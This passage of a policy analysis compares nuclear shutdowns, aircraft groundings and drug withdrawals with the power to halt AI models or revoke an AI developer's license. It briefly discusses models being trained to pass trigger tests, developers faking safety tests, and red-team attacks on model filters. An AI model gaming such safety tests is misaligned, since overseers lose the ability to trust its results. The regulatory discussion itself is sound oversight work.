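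The orders rested purely on the new-knowledge ground, since none of the owners was at fault. Some engineering firms had accepted this method when they designed the plants, and the NRC had issued no specific guidance until December 1974. The NRC admitted in its *Responses to Questions in June 26, 1979 Letter from Senator Gary Hart* that it had not gone back to check older plants.

The danger was also remote. Denton had testified that the yearly chance of an earthquake stronger than the plants were designed to withstand was between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, or between 1 in 2,300 and 1 in 23,000 over the 162 days that Surry 1 stayed under the order. The NRC warned that such estimates can differ more than tenfold. It still ordered the shutdowns because one earthquake could both break the pipes that cool the reactor and disable the emergency cooling. In the earlier formula for halting first,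 p was very small and H was very large.

Two weeks after the orders, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down. The senator asked why the NRC had let some reactors of the same make keep running during repairs. The agency replied that a repeat would need several failures in a particular order, while a single earthquake could cause the pipe accident. It later closed all the other reactors of that make for a time. Officials seem to have found it easier to act on a clear calculation than on a complicated accident.

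### Peach Bottom and the count of shutdowns

In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that control room staff had been sleeping on duty. The equipment was sound, but the agency no longer trusted the people running it. The owner had to replace managers and retrain operators, and the plant stayed closed for about two years. A regulator that caught an AI developer faking its safety tests would have similar reason to distrust the people running the company.

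*Nuclear Regulation* (2004), by the congressional auditor GAO, describes the Peach Bottom order as the only enforcement order to shut an operating plant in the NRC's 28-year history. That count seems to leave out orders over design or equipment, since it doesn't include the 1979 orders or those of July 1983, when the NRC ordered five reactors closed within 30 days for inspection of cracked pipes (The Christian Science Monitor's *Panel orders 5 A-reactors shut for faults in pipes*).

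### Davis-Besse

The NRC also drafted an order that it never issued. In spring 2001, inspections at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found large cracks in the tubes that pass through the lid of a reactor vessel. If such a tube broke off, cooling water would escape. In August the NRC asked the plants most at risk to inspect their lids by December 31 or explain why they could safely wait. An inspection required a shutdown, and FirstEnergy, which owned the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to wait for its planned refueling at the end of March 2002.

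By mid-September, NRC staff had concluded that the plant met only one of five safety principles. All six other reactors by the same manufacturer had cracked tubes. The staff drafted a shutdown order, which went to the commissioners for information on November 21. Officials told FirstEnergy about the order and asked whether the company could do anything to change their minds. The next day it offered to lower the operating temperature from 605 to 598 degrees Fahrenheit, to have an operator ready to start emergency cooling, and to shut down by February 16. The NRC accepted within days, though one NRC official described the measures to GAO as "window dressing".

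On March 7, 2002, during the shutdown, FirstEnergy discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole the size of a pineapple through the reactor's six-inch steel lid. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick held back the water, and it was bulging and showed signs of cracking. The plant did not get permission to restart until March 2004.

In December 2002 the NRC's Inspector General concluded that the delay was "driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on the owner. The NRC's chairman, Meserve, rejected this on behalf of the whole commission in a memo to the Inspector General, *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel* (2003). He argued that the expert staff had agreed unanimously that the plant could run safely until February, that the cracks proved to be within the range they had predicted, and that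 nobody at the agency had known about the hole.

Meserve is right that people who didn't know about the hole can't be blamed for not acting on it. But GAO found no records that supported or refuted the alleged financial motive. The NRC didn't document the meeting where it made the decision, and it took a year to send FirstEnergy its assessment. A regulator that negotiates privately with a company and keeps no records can't later show that it put safety first.

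The standard of proof may have mattered more than the money. According to GAO, officials believed they needed direct proof of a leak, which they could get only by shutting the plant for the inspection that was in dispute. GAO called this a "Catch-22". The Inspector General made a similar finding, and Meserve denied that the agency had ever required absolute proof. An AI regulator could avoid this problem more easily, because testers can usually examine a model while it is running. The regulator would still need a legal right to test models that a company keeps for internal use.

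The NRC also depended on what FirstEnergy told it. A jury later convicted a former Davis-Besse employee, David Geisen, of making false statements to the agency, and in 2006 the company agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution.

### How long the halts lasted

None of these orders had an expiry date, and each ended when the regulator was satisfied. The table shows what the FRONTIER Act would have required to cover the same periods, assuming every order under the Act ran for its maximum length.

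| Halt | Length | Orders needed under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| 737-9 | 18 days | Provisional |
| DC-10 | 37 days | Provisional |
| Maine Yankee | 72 days | Provisional and final |
| Surry 1 | 162 days | Provisional and final, renewed once |
| 737 MAX | 616 days | Provisional and final, renewed six times |
| Peach Bottom | about 750 days | Provisional and final, renewed seven times |

The shortest halts fit within 45 days because officials knew exactly what to inspect. The Boeing 737 MAX grounding would have needed a new written finding every three months. Writing these would have taken little work while the repair was unfinished, but each of the six renewals would have given Boeing a chance to lobby for letting the order lapse.

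### Whether the analogy holds for an AI model

Aviation regulators can count accidents. The MAX had two fatal crashes in little more than half a million flights, many times the rate of the previous 737s, and both crashes were public. Regulators could count AI harms this way only for smaller ones, such as break-ins, and only if companies report them. They can't use this approach for the disasters that the two House bills mainly aim to prevent, because waiting for a second one would be unacceptable. Mark and Scher point out that the government created the FAA in response to a midair collision over the Grand Canyon in 1956, and warn that waiting for a disaster before acting on AI may be too late.

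The 1979 reactor orders are the better precedent because the NRC acted on a calculation, not in response to an accident. But NRC engineers had equations for the loads on a pipe and rough odds for earthquakes. No comparable method exists for estimating how likely Marlow 4 is to help someone release a virus.

Groundings are also easy to enforce because the FAA has a register of every US aircraft, a plane in the air is hard to hide, and nobody can quickly copy an airliner. Reactor shutdowns are even easier to enforce, since the NRC keeps its own inspectors at every operating plant. If Marlow runs a model on its own servers, a suspension of public access is also easy to enforce, because customers would notice if the model came back. A suspension of internal use is harder to enforce, and no suspension can be enforced once the weights are public. Repairs could be faster for AI, since Marlow could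 fix every copy it controls in a day, while airlines had to modify the MAX plane by plane.

The third premise is that users have a substitute. When the FAA grounded the MAX, airlines canceled flights and kept older planes in service, which probably made passengers safer. The premise also holds for most customers of a halted AI model, who could switch even faster, to a rival's model or an earlier version. But attackers can switch too, and the substitute may be just as dangerous. Regulators would then have to do what the NRC did in 1979, when it searched the whole industry for plants that had used one bad method. By October it had found the method in more than a dozen other operating plants. It ordered none of them to close, in most cases because the method affected only a few of their pipes, but some owners shut down voluntarily.

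Foreign regulators put pressure on the FAA in 2019 because they had the power to ground planes and the expertise to defend the decision. Few governments currently have both the legal authority and the testers to do the same for AI. The European Commission has a recall power but is not known to have used it. AI also has nothing like the treaty under which countries recognize each other's airworthiness certificates.

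The Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, can also restrain a regulator. In 1979 the FAA barred foreign DC-10s from US airspace, although European authorities had cleared their own DC-10s to fly again on June 19. A federal appeals court held in 1981 that the ban was unlawful because the treaty required the United States to recognize other countries' airworthiness certificates. If governments ever agree to recognize each other's AI licenses, they should keep the right to suspend a foreign model in an emergency.

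The analogy is weakest on agreed repair criteria. The owners of the five reactors knew they had to meet an existing engineering code, and airlines with 737-9s knew which bolts to check. Even the MAX repair, which took 20 months, ended with a list of changes that engineers could test one at a time. The developer of a dangerous AI model can show that a new filter blocks a known attack, as Anthropic did in June, but not that it will block new ones.

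The NRC's handling of the reactors suggests a partial answer. It checked the owners' new calculations by making them solve benchmark problems whose answers Brookhaven National Laboratory had worked out independently. The laboratory then re-solved one real piping problem from each affected plant and compared results. A regulator could check Marlow's repair in a similar way, by having a government laboratory attack the repaired model with methods that Marlow has not seen.

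## Withdrawal of approved drugs as a precedent

Drugs are like AI models, and unlike aircraft and reactors, in that their dangers often appear only after release. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug after tests on perhaps a few thousand people, and then millions may take it in conditions that nobody tested. The agency has therefore had to withdraw approval of drugs whose makers had done nothing wrong.

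### How the FDA ends an approval

Under the *Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1938), no company may sell a new drug across state lines without an approved application. Section 505(e), which lawyers cite as 21 U.S.C. 355(e), requires the Secretary of Health and Human Services, who normally acts through the FDA, to withdraw the approval on any of several findings:

- The drug is unsafe.
- New evidence, including "tests by new methods", means that the drug is no longer shown to be safe.
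- Substantial evidence that the drug works is lacking.
- The application contained an untrue statement of a material fact.

The second finding would fit Marlow 4 if it passed its tests in 2027 and failed a better one in 2028. The FDA would have to prove only that the evidence no longer supports a drug's safety, not that the drug is dangerous. A Commerce Secretary using the FRONTIER Act would have to find an imminent catastrophe.

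The company gets notice and an opportunity for a hearing before its drug's approval is withdrawn, and the drug stays on sale in the meantime. If there is "an imminent hazard to the public health", however, the Secretary can suspend the approval immediately and hold an expedited hearing afterwards. The Secretary can't delegate that decision, even to the FDA.

The FDA has few options between these two procedures. In a lawsuit over the abortion pill mifepristone, a judge asked what the agency could do at once if it saw a problem during a review. Government lawyers replied, in FDA's *Federal Defendants' Supplemental Brief* (2026), that suspension is the only interim order. Requiring a new warning on a label can take 75 days of notice, discussion and drafting before the FDA issues the order. For new limits on distribution, the company can get 120 days to propose changes and the FDA has 180 days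 to act on them, though it may move faster. A regulator in that position may do nothing for months because its only fast measure is too drastic. Both House bills avoid this by allowing narrow emergency orders.

### Phenformin, the only emergency suspension

Phenformin was a diabetes pill that sometimes caused lactic acidosis, a buildup of acid in the blood that killed about half the patients who developed it. The FDA's outside advisers unanimously recommended taking the drug off the market in October 1976. A consumer organization, the Health Research Group, petitioned for an immediate suspension on April 22, 1977. The FDA held a public hearing in May and started ordinary withdrawal proceedings. Joseph Califano, the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare, used his power of immediate suspension on July 25, 94 days after the petition.

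FDA staff had estimated that phenformin was killing four to 60 people a month and that ordinary proceedings would take another six to 12 months. Califano weighed the severity and likelihood of harm during that time against the risk to patients of losing the drug, much like the earlier formula for halting before a hearing. He also asked whether milder measures would work and whether the ordinary process would probably end in withdrawal. That last question would be a useful check on AI halt orders, because an official who expects to lose the hearing has a weak case for acting before it.

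Doctors and patients sued, arguing that a hazard known for years could not be imminent. In his *Memorandum and Order*, Judge Corcoran refused to block the suspension. He held that an imminent hazard need not be a crisis, and that a substantial likelihood of serious harm before the ordinary process ended was enough. A court could read "impending" in the FRONTIER Act the same way, but not easily, because this test depends on how long the ordinary process takes, and the bill has no slower procedure for halting a model.

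Califano allowed 90 days for the market to wind down and arranged limited distribution for the few patients who needed the drug. The FDA estimated that 12 to 180 people would have died in those 90 days if use had not fallen. Corcoran still found the delay reasonable because most patients had to move to another treatment in an orderly way.

No Secretary is known to have used the power since. Margaret Heckler later declined to use it against two arthritis drugs, partly because their death rates from two blood disorders were below the range that the phenformin decision had found unacceptable, according to *Phenylbutazone/Oxyphenbutazone Labeling Revisions Requested by Heckler* in the drug-industry trade publication Pink Sheet. The phenformin decision had become the benchmark, and the first AI halt order could likewise become one for later orders, so its written findings would matter well beyond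 the model in question.

### Permission on early evidence

Under accelerated approval, the FDA lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease on early evidence, usually an effect such as slower tumor growth that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to show that benefit. If the trial fails, the FDA may withdraw the approval.

The FDA gave the cancer drug Avastin accelerated approval for breast cancer in February 2008. Later trials did not confirm enough benefit to justify the risks, and in December 2010 the FDA proposed to withdraw that use. The maker, Genentech, part of Roche, refused to give it up and asked for a hearing. Outside advisers voted 6–0 against the company in June 2011, and the FDA's commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, withdrew the approval on November 18, 11 months after the proposal (Karst 2011, *FDA Withdraws Avastin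 Breast Cancer Indication Approval*). Avastin stayed on sale for other cancers, so doctors could still legally prescribe it for breast cancer. An AI developer that runs a model on its own servers could enforce a ban on one use much better.

Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature births, took far longer to withdraw. The FDA approved it in February 2011 because one trial had found fewer early births. In 2019, a second trial of about 1,700 women found that it neither reduced early births nor made babies healthier. The FDA's drug center proposed withdrawal on October 5, 2020, and the company asked for a hearing nine days later.

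The FDA took ten months to grant the request for a hearing, which was held 14 months later. According to Witten (2023), in *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations*, much of that time was spent on disputes over documents, the choice of advisers and the wording of the questions put to them. The advisers voted 15–0 that the second trial had not confirmed the benefit, and 14–1 against leaving Makena on the market during another trial. The FDA issued its final order on April 6, 2023, 913 days after proposing withdrawal. According to AgencyIQ's *Accelerated Removal*, the agency had needed only 207 days to review the application it approved.

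Covis, which by then owned Makena, argued that the second trial had enrolled women at lower risk. It pointed to a subgroup of 87 women who, by a new measure, seemed to benefit. FDA staff replied that the company had devised these analyses after seeing the results. An AI developer whose model failed a safety test could similarly look for a set of prompts on which it did well. The regulator should therefore set the measure and the passing score before the test.

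### The 2022 law

In December 2022 Congress let the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. The same law shortened the procedure for withdrawing that approval. The company now gets notice, a meeting with the commissioner or a delegate, and a written appeal, and the public can comment. The FDA has to consult outside advisers only if the company asks and they have not already considered the question. Makena went through the old procedure because its case had already begun.

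Pepaxto, a blood cancer drug, was the first drug the agency withdrew under the new rules, after a trial in which patients taking it appeared to die sooner. Pink Sheet's *Oncopeptides' Pepaxto Withdrawal Speeds Through In 7 Months Under Expedited Procedures* reports that this was the fastest of three ordered withdrawals of accelerated approvals. It was also an easy case, because the company had stopped selling Pepaxto in the United States in 2021 and the advisers had voted 14–2 against the drug in September 2022, before the formal proposal. The withdrawal came 17 months after that vote.

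### When the company pulls the drug itself

Most withdrawals happen without a hearing. eCFR's *Withdrawal of approval of an application or abbreviated application* lets the FDA ask a company to waive its hearing and voluntarily take a drug off the market. If the company agrees, the FDA publishes a notice that summarizes both sides' reasons.

Merck voluntarily withdrew its painkiller Vioxx on September 30, 2004, about a week after learning that patients taking it in a company trial had roughly twice as many heart attacks and strokes as those taking a placebo. The trial was testing whether Vioxx prevented colon polyps. A less clear warning had come in 2000, when another trial found more heart attacks with Vioxx than with an older painkiller. The FDA responded with a label change in 2002, and Merck kept selling the drug until the 2004 result.

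Sarepta initially resisted the FDA over Elevidys, its gene therapy for a fatal muscle disease. Two teenagers had died of liver failure after treatment, and a patient in a trial of a related Sarepta therapy had also died. On July 18, 2025, the FDA asked Sarepta to stop all shipments of Elevidys. The company refused, saying it would keep supplying patients who could still walk, since both teenagers had lost that ability. Three days later it agreed to a pause, citing its need for a good working relationship with the agency. On July 28, the FDA recommended lifting the pause for patients who could walk, and in November it narrowed the approval to them and required its most serious warning.

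Sarepta's first refusal was therefore partly right, but the company could hardly keep refusing. Elevidys is a biological product, and separate rules let the FDA commissioner suspend its license over a danger to health. Sarepta also needed the agency's approval for every future drug. Under the FRONTIER Act, Marlow would not need approval for its next model, so a Commerce official asking for a pause would have much less influence over Marlow than the FDA had over Sarepta.

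| Drug | Period measured | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Phenformin | Petition to suspension order | 94 days |
| Avastin, for breast cancer | Proposal to order | 11 months |
| Makena | Proposal to order | 30 months |
| Pepaxto | Proposal to order | 7 months |
| Vioxx | Trial result to voluntary withdrawal | About a week |
| Elevidys | Request to agreed pause | 3 days |

The table makes voluntary withdrawal look better than it is, because companies tend to withdraw a drug when the evidence against it is damning and fight when it is doubtful. Merck also had to fear lawsuits from patients, which eventually cost it $4.85 billion, while Marlow's liability for what criminals do with its model is much less certain. A voluntary withdrawal also binds only the company that agrees to it. The FDA preferred a formal order for Makena partly because it would remove the generic versions at the same time.

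### Who gains from delay

One adviser abstained on whether Makena worked because she thought nobody could say that it didn't. Under drug law that uncertainty counts against the company, Covis, which has to keep showing that its product works. Yet Covis kept selling Makena for the 30 months the FDA took to establish that the evidence was missing, and the public bore the consequences of the delay. At $20 million a day, another 30 months (913 days) on the market would be worth over $18 billion to Marlow, far more than any legal bill.

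The law could instead end the permission unless the company produces the evidence by a set date. According to FDAnews, researchers led by Holly Fernandez Lynch of the University of Pennsylvania suggest a similar approach, in which companies would commit in advance to withdraw a drug if its trial failed and the FDA would write that promise into the approval. The drugmaker Amylyx made such a pledge. Pink Sheet's *Amylyx's ALS Pledge Vs. FDA's Obscure Withdrawal Authority* contrasts it with the FDA's slow formal power to withdraw drugs. When the trial of Amylyx's drug for the nerve disease ALS failed in March 2024, the company began withdrawing it within four weeks.

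### Users who depend on the product

Califano allowed a 90-day wind-down for phenformin, which was killing people. The FDA refused one for Makena, whose main fault was that it didn't work, although Covis had asked for 21 weeks so that women could finish their treatment (Pink Sheet's *End Of An Accelerated Approval Odyssey*). The difference makes sense if a wind-down depends on what users lose by stopping. A diabetic who stops a pill without a replacement may become very ill, while the FDA had no good evidence that women lost anything by stopping Makena.

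As with a drug withdrawal, a regulator halting Marlow 4 should consider how much time each group of users needs to switch. A hospital that schedules operations with the model could have several weeks, but the biology functions would close immediately. Someone who uses it to draft emails needs no wind-down.

### A confirmatory trial for an AI model

Safety tests before release are like the early evidence for a drug, because both measure something that may predict harm in use. Some follow-up tests would be easy. Suppose Marlow's license requires its biology filter to miss fewer than one dangerous request in 10,000. If the filter's true failure rate is r, the chance that it blocks all of n independent test requests is (1 − r)^n. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives r of about 3/n. Testers who saw no failures in 30,000 requests could therefore be 95 percent confident that the filter met the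 standard, at least for requests like those they tried. Attackers will look for other kinds, a problem that drug trials rarely have.

The same arithmetic rules out a direct trial of catastrophic risk. Showing with that confidence that a model causes a disaster less than once in 1,000 years of use would take about 3,000 years of disaster-free use. Regulators would have to settle for an intermediate result. Researchers could randomly assign biology beginners to work with or without Marlow 4 on harmless laboratory tasks that require the same skills as making a virus, and compare how many succeed. A large difference would be strong evidence of danger, but a small one would be weaker evidence about skilled users, so the license might require a second trial with trained biologists.

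A trial also needs a group that goes without the product. The patient representative in the Makena case said that if the drug were on sale, she would find a way to get it rather than be randomly assigned in a trial. In the AI trial, the beginners working without Marlow 4 would also have to avoid rival models, which is feasible in a supervised laboratory but not in a study of ordinary customers.

*Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) proposes that regulators agree on the requirements for an AI model during its training, along with an experiment for each, and impose safety duties that continue after release. A confirmatory trial with a deadline would fit that scheme, but Salvador warns that reliable experiments are one of the main things it lacks.

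### Years against months

Mark and Scher warn that administrative procedure may be too slow for AI. If Marlow releases a new model every six months, a case as long as Makena's would last through five releases. A trial that takes eight weeks, plus four for analysis, would produce results halfway through the model's time as the company's leading product.

The result of a case still matters after the model has been replaced, because customers may keep using the old model and its successor may have the same dangerous ability. The FDA told the makers of generic Makena at the start that they would lose their approvals if the original lost its own. An AI regulator could similarly announce that Marlow 5 may not go on sale until it passes the test that Marlow 4 failed. Marlow would then gain little by dragging out the case until Marlow 4 was obsolete.

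If the license expired after four months unless Marlow had filed the agreed results, Marlow would also gain much less from delay. But under the Administrative Procedure Act's rule on timely renewals, Marlow 4 could still stay on sale for years if the regulator was slow to decide. Congress would have to exempt these licenses from that rule and give the regulator a deadline for reading the results.

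## Whether regulators would revoke the license of a systemically important AI firm

Merck withdrew Vioxx and stayed in business on its other drugs. An AI developer that lost a license covering the whole firm would have nothing left to sell. A government might be unwilling to do that to a systemically important firm, meaning one whose sudden closure would do serious harm to the wider economy or to public services. The argument for this doubt runs as follows:

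- Closing a large AI developer harms its customers, its suppliers and the economy.
- The harm grows with the size of the firm.
- Voters and investors would blame the regulator and elected officials.
- Officials therefore won't revoke the license, and the firm's managers know it.
- So the threat of revocation doesn't deter the firm from breaking the rules.

If this is right, revocation works only against small developers, and for large ones the enforcement pyramid has no top.

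### The regulator's choice

A regulator who cares only about the public interest should revoke a license if

p × k × H > C

This formula extends the earlier one for halting a useful model to a whole firm and adds k, the share of the harm that closure would prevent.

Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that Marlow's models will lead to a $100 billion disaster. Closing Marlow would prevent only half of the expected harm, or $10 billion, because some attackers would switch to a rival's model. Closure would cost $1.8 billion if customers need three months to move elsewhere and their losses roughly equal Marlow's sales of $20 million a day. The regulator should therefore revoke the license.

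Now suppose that a company of Anthropic's size poses the same danger. Anthropic's sales in the third quarter of 2026 were $16.8 billion, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Closing such a company for three months would cost more than the $10 billion of harm it averted, so the regulator should leave it open. Size changes the answer because the cost of closure grows with sales, while the danger of a model that can help make a virus hardly does, since one criminal with access is enough. The argument is weaker for cyberattacks by AI agents, because a company with more chips can run more agents, so H grows too.

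Officials may also give too little weight to averted harm, because the victims of a closure know whom to blame, while nobody can identify the disaster it prevented. If an official gives averted harm a quarter of its proper weight, closing Marlow still appears justified, since the discounted benefit of $2.5 billion exceeds the $1.8 billion cost. For the larger company, closure would be in the public interest once the possible disaster reached $168 billion, but the official would not act until it reached $672 billion.

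However, a threat can deter even when it is unlikely to be carried out. Press reports in October put Anthropic's expected market value at $1.5 trillion or more. At that value, a 1 percent chance of losing everything is an expected loss of at least $15 billion, far more than the $600 million Marlow gained by faking a month of tests in the earlier example. The argument therefore holds only if managers believe that revocation is almost impossible. There is weak evidence that they don't believe this. CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing* reports that the company's share prospectus warned investors of "disproportionate regulatory action", though companies list even remote risks in a prospectus.

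### How much depends on the largest developers

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), its October application to sell shares to the public, is the best recent source on the size of a frontier developer. OpenAI has no comparable prospectus because it has put off its own listing until next year. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. More than 11,900 customers, including over half of the Fortune 500, each brought in at least $100,000 over twelve months.

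These figures show wide use, but not necessarily dependence, since a company with billions in sales can spend $100,000 on software it could drop next week. The five largest customers matter more because they provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue over nine months, or roughly $1.7 billion each. For government, the best clue is that the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products after blacklisting the company, which suggests that a large institution needs months to switch even when its leaders want to.

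Anthropic's direct sales are still a small part of the economy. At the third-quarter rate, they would total about $67 billion a year, or 0.2 percent of US output. The economy is more exposed to Anthropic's financial commitments. The Wall Street Journal, which thezvi quotes, reported that Anthropic owes around $450 billion under cloud computing agreements over the next seven to ten years and can't cancel most of them. The New York Times counted up to $807 billion when it included conditional agreements, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*.

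Suppliers have borrowed heavily to build the data centers that such customers will use. The economist Gerald Epstein told Polychroniou in *Taxpayers Must Not Be on the Hook* that the five largest cloud companies put over 30 percent of their 2025 revenue into capital spending, and that the share should pass 40 percent by the end of 2026. Many deals are also circular, with suppliers investing in their own customers. The columnist Daniel Horowitz, in *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*, cites an International Monetary Fund count of 14 deals since 2023 that tied about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt to $1.4 trillion in promised revenue.

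Steve Eisman, an investor known for betting against the US housing market before 2008, says the economy would go into recession "immediately" if OpenAI went bankrupt (Asianet Newsable's *Steve Eisman Warns OpenAI Is Now So Important*). He wasn't predicting a bankruptcy, and he offered no model for the claim. A bankruptcy caused by weak demand would leave data centers idle, whereas after a revocation the developer's customers would still want AI, and rivals could rent the chips to serve them. The economic damage from a revocation would therefore depend on whether investors expected regulators to close other developers too.

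Investors react strongly to bad news about a single company. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, lost about $1 trillion in market value within days when its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November. But a fall in share prices isn't an equal loss to the public. Nvidia's factories and engineers were as productive after the resignation as before it.

A temporary suspension would also be much less likely to bankrupt a large developer than a small one. Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. At the rate it spent in the first half of 2026, that would cover almost four years of operating costs without any sales, although its computing bills are rising fast. A startup with three months of cash might not survive a single final order under the FRONTIER Act.

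### Whom voters would blame

President Trump's response to Huang's resignation supports the claim that officials protect important AI companies. Trump lobbied Nvidia's board, which reinstated Huang 11 days after he resigned. Horowitz adds that Trump later suggested the government could take a stake in Nvidia. If the government owned part of a developer, it would lose money by revoking the developer's license.

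But officials can also expect blame for letting a dangerous company keep operating. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice of candidate in November, though some of those voters were probably concerned about electricity bills rather than catastrophic risks.

Some politicians promise to let AI companies fail. In *No AI company is too big to fail*, Senator Adam Schiff (2026) says that Congress should refuse any taxpayer bailout of the industry, which he puts at 3.6 percent of the US economy, with nearly $1 trillion of new investment this year. He is writing about companies that can't pay their debts, not about closing a profitable company for safety reasons. Like the threat of revocation, his promise is weak because it is easy to make before a crisis. Schiff himself recounts that the officials who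 had called the financial system sound before 2008 later asked Congress to bail it out.

### Arthur Andersen and HSBC

Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, had about 85,000 employees when prosecutors charged it with obstructing justice in March 2002. Its staff had shredded documents about Enron, an energy company that had hidden its debts. Clients left within weeks. After a jury convicted the firm in June, it gave up its right to audit public companies and lost nearly all of its business. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had given the jury faulty instructions, but the ruling came too late to save the firm.

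The case shows that a government will sometimes destroy a very large firm, so the doubt about revocation doesn't always hold. It also made later officials more cautious. When the accounting firm KPMG admitted to selling fraudulent tax shelters in 2005, only four large accounting firms remained, and losing another would have left many companies struggling to find an auditor. Prosecutors let KPMG pay $456 million and avoid a trial under a deferred prosecution agreement, which suspends a criminal charge while the company keeps certain promises. Closing one of three leading AI developers would likewise make it harder for a regulator to close another.

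HSBC, a London-based bank, admitted in December 2012 that it had failed to stop Mexican and Colombian drug traffickers from laundering at least $881 million through its American subsidiary. It paid $1.9 billion under a deferred prosecution agreement. A money-laundering conviction would have obliged the federal bank regulator to hold a hearing on whether to revoke the subsidiary's charter, its license to operate. Lanny Breuer, the prosecutor in charge, said that HSBC would almost certainly have lost that license if he had brought charges, and that the whole banking system would have suffered. In 2016 the Republican staff of a House committee reported that Justice Department leaders had overruled officials who wanted to prosecute.

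Three months after the HSBC settlement, Attorney General Eric Holder told senators that the size of some banks made it difficult to prosecute them. He later backed away from the remark. *Too Big to Jail* (2014), by the legal scholar Brandon Garrett, found that in about two-thirds of such settlements prosecutors also charged no individual employees. The threat of prison might deter managers even if they were sure that their company would survive.

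Officials may have overestimated the danger, however. Gabriel Markoff's *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* (2013) found no publicly traded company that had failed because of a federal conviction between 2001 and 2010. Prosecutors later became bolder. TD Bank's American arm pleaded guilty in October 2024 to a conspiracy that included money laundering. The bank paid about $3 billion and kept its charter. Regulators capped the assets of its American retail banks at $434 billion, which prevented them from growing but let them keep serving customers.

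The comparison with banks has limits. A bank can collapse within a day if depositors rush to withdraw their money, and its failure can bring down other banks that lent to it. Marlow 4's users have no deposits to withdraw. But governments know how to protect a failed bank's customers. When regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023, the government guaranteed every deposit within two days. No fund or agency could similarly protect a hospital whose scheduling system ran on Marlow 4.

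### Making action cheaper

A regulator reluctant to close a large AI firm can suspend one of its models instead. Oninvest reported that Anthropic's older models kept running without restrictions when the company withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. If an older model gave customers of the large company in the example 90 percent of the suspended model's value, a three-month suspension would cost about $1.7 billion instead of $16.8 billion, and even the official who gives averted harm a quarter of its proper weight would act.

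That figure holds only if suspending the model prevents as much harm as closing the company, which may not be true. The older model might be able to do the same damage, as Anthropic implied in defending Fable 5. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) objects more broadly to regulating single models, because powerful systems now combine several models with other software, and their dangers come partly from the combination and the computing power behind it. A regulator who suspends one model might therefore leave most of a dangerous system in place. Suspending a model is also a poor response to a company that fakes its safety tests, because the same managers will test the next model.

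Planning a wind-down in advance could make it less disruptive to close the whole firm. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires the largest banks to file plans for going through bankruptcy without destabilizing the financial system. In 2016, regulators rejected five large banks' plans as not credible. When Wells Fargo's revised plan also fell short, they barred the bank from some kinds of expansion until it produced a better one.

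An AI developer's plan could list the hospitals, utilities and agencies that rely on its models and name a substitute for each. It could also set aside money to pay the staff who keep the weights secure after closure, and settle in advance which rival would take over the company's rented chips. Regulators would need to test the plan, for example by making the company move a few willing customers to their substitutes each year. Otherwise the developer would have an incentive to write a plan that made closure look too expensive to carry out.

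Governments may not use a wind-down plan even if it is sound. Credit Suisse had one when it nearly collapsed in March 2023, but the Swiss government arranged for its rival UBS to buy it instead. The finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, said that following the plan would probably have set off an international financial crisis, though an international review later concluded that the plan could have worked. Officials in an emergency prefer the option they think least likely to go wrong, and they may doubt a plan to wind down an AI developer because no government has ever done it.

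Closing a developer also disrupts customers less if they already use several suppliers. Governments could require public hospitals and agencies to keep a second AI supplier ready, but rivals might not have enough capacity to replace a large developer. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, and no rival is likely to keep that much computing capacity idle. Rivals could take over the closed developer's rented chips, but adapting their software to different hardware would take time. A second supplier would not help if researchers found the same flaw in every leading model.

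### Taking the decision out of officials' hands

A law could instead require the regulator to act when a measurable condition is met, so that officials could not be accused of choosing to close the company. American banking law has worked this way since 1991. If a bank's capital falls below a set level, regulators normally have to take it over within 90 days. An AI law could require suspension whenever a government test showed that a model gave a beginner dangerous help with a virus.

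Triggers tend to measure the wrong thing, though. Silicon Valley Bank counted as well capitalized until shortly before it failed, because its official ratio left out large losses on its bonds. Developers would also train their models to pass any test used as a trigger. And officials can avoid setting off a trigger, as prosecutors did when they avoided convicting HSBC of money laundering because they feared the charter hearing that the law required after a conviction. An AI regulator could similarly put off a test that it expected a major developer to fail.

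If a license lapses unless the regulator renews it, officials have to defend each renewal, and a timid regulator no longer favors the company by doing nothing. But closing the company would still do just as much harm. The expiry date would be known in advance, so the company would have months to warn its customers and lobby Congress, and officials could renew the license with a few new conditions. Short license terms would work better for single models than for whole companies, because customers could use the company's other products.

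Congress could also give the power to revoke licenses to officials whom the president can't easily fire. The FRONTIER Act instead gives it to the Secretary of Commerce, whom the president can fire at will. An independent commission might worry less about being blamed for a closure, especially if its members served long terms. But the Supreme Court has limited how far Congress can protect officials from dismissal, and in 2020 it struck down such protection for the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. An independent agency may also back down, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did when it let the Davis-Besse plant run past the inspection date it had set.

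### Using the power too readily

The opposite worry is that a government would revoke a license too easily if it disliked the company. In the regulator's inequality, political gain can take the place of averted harm. A president whose supporters enjoy seeing a company punished may gain more than he loses by revoking its license, even if p is close to zero. Closing the company may cost the public billions, but his supporters will tolerate that more readily than if he had closed a company they liked.

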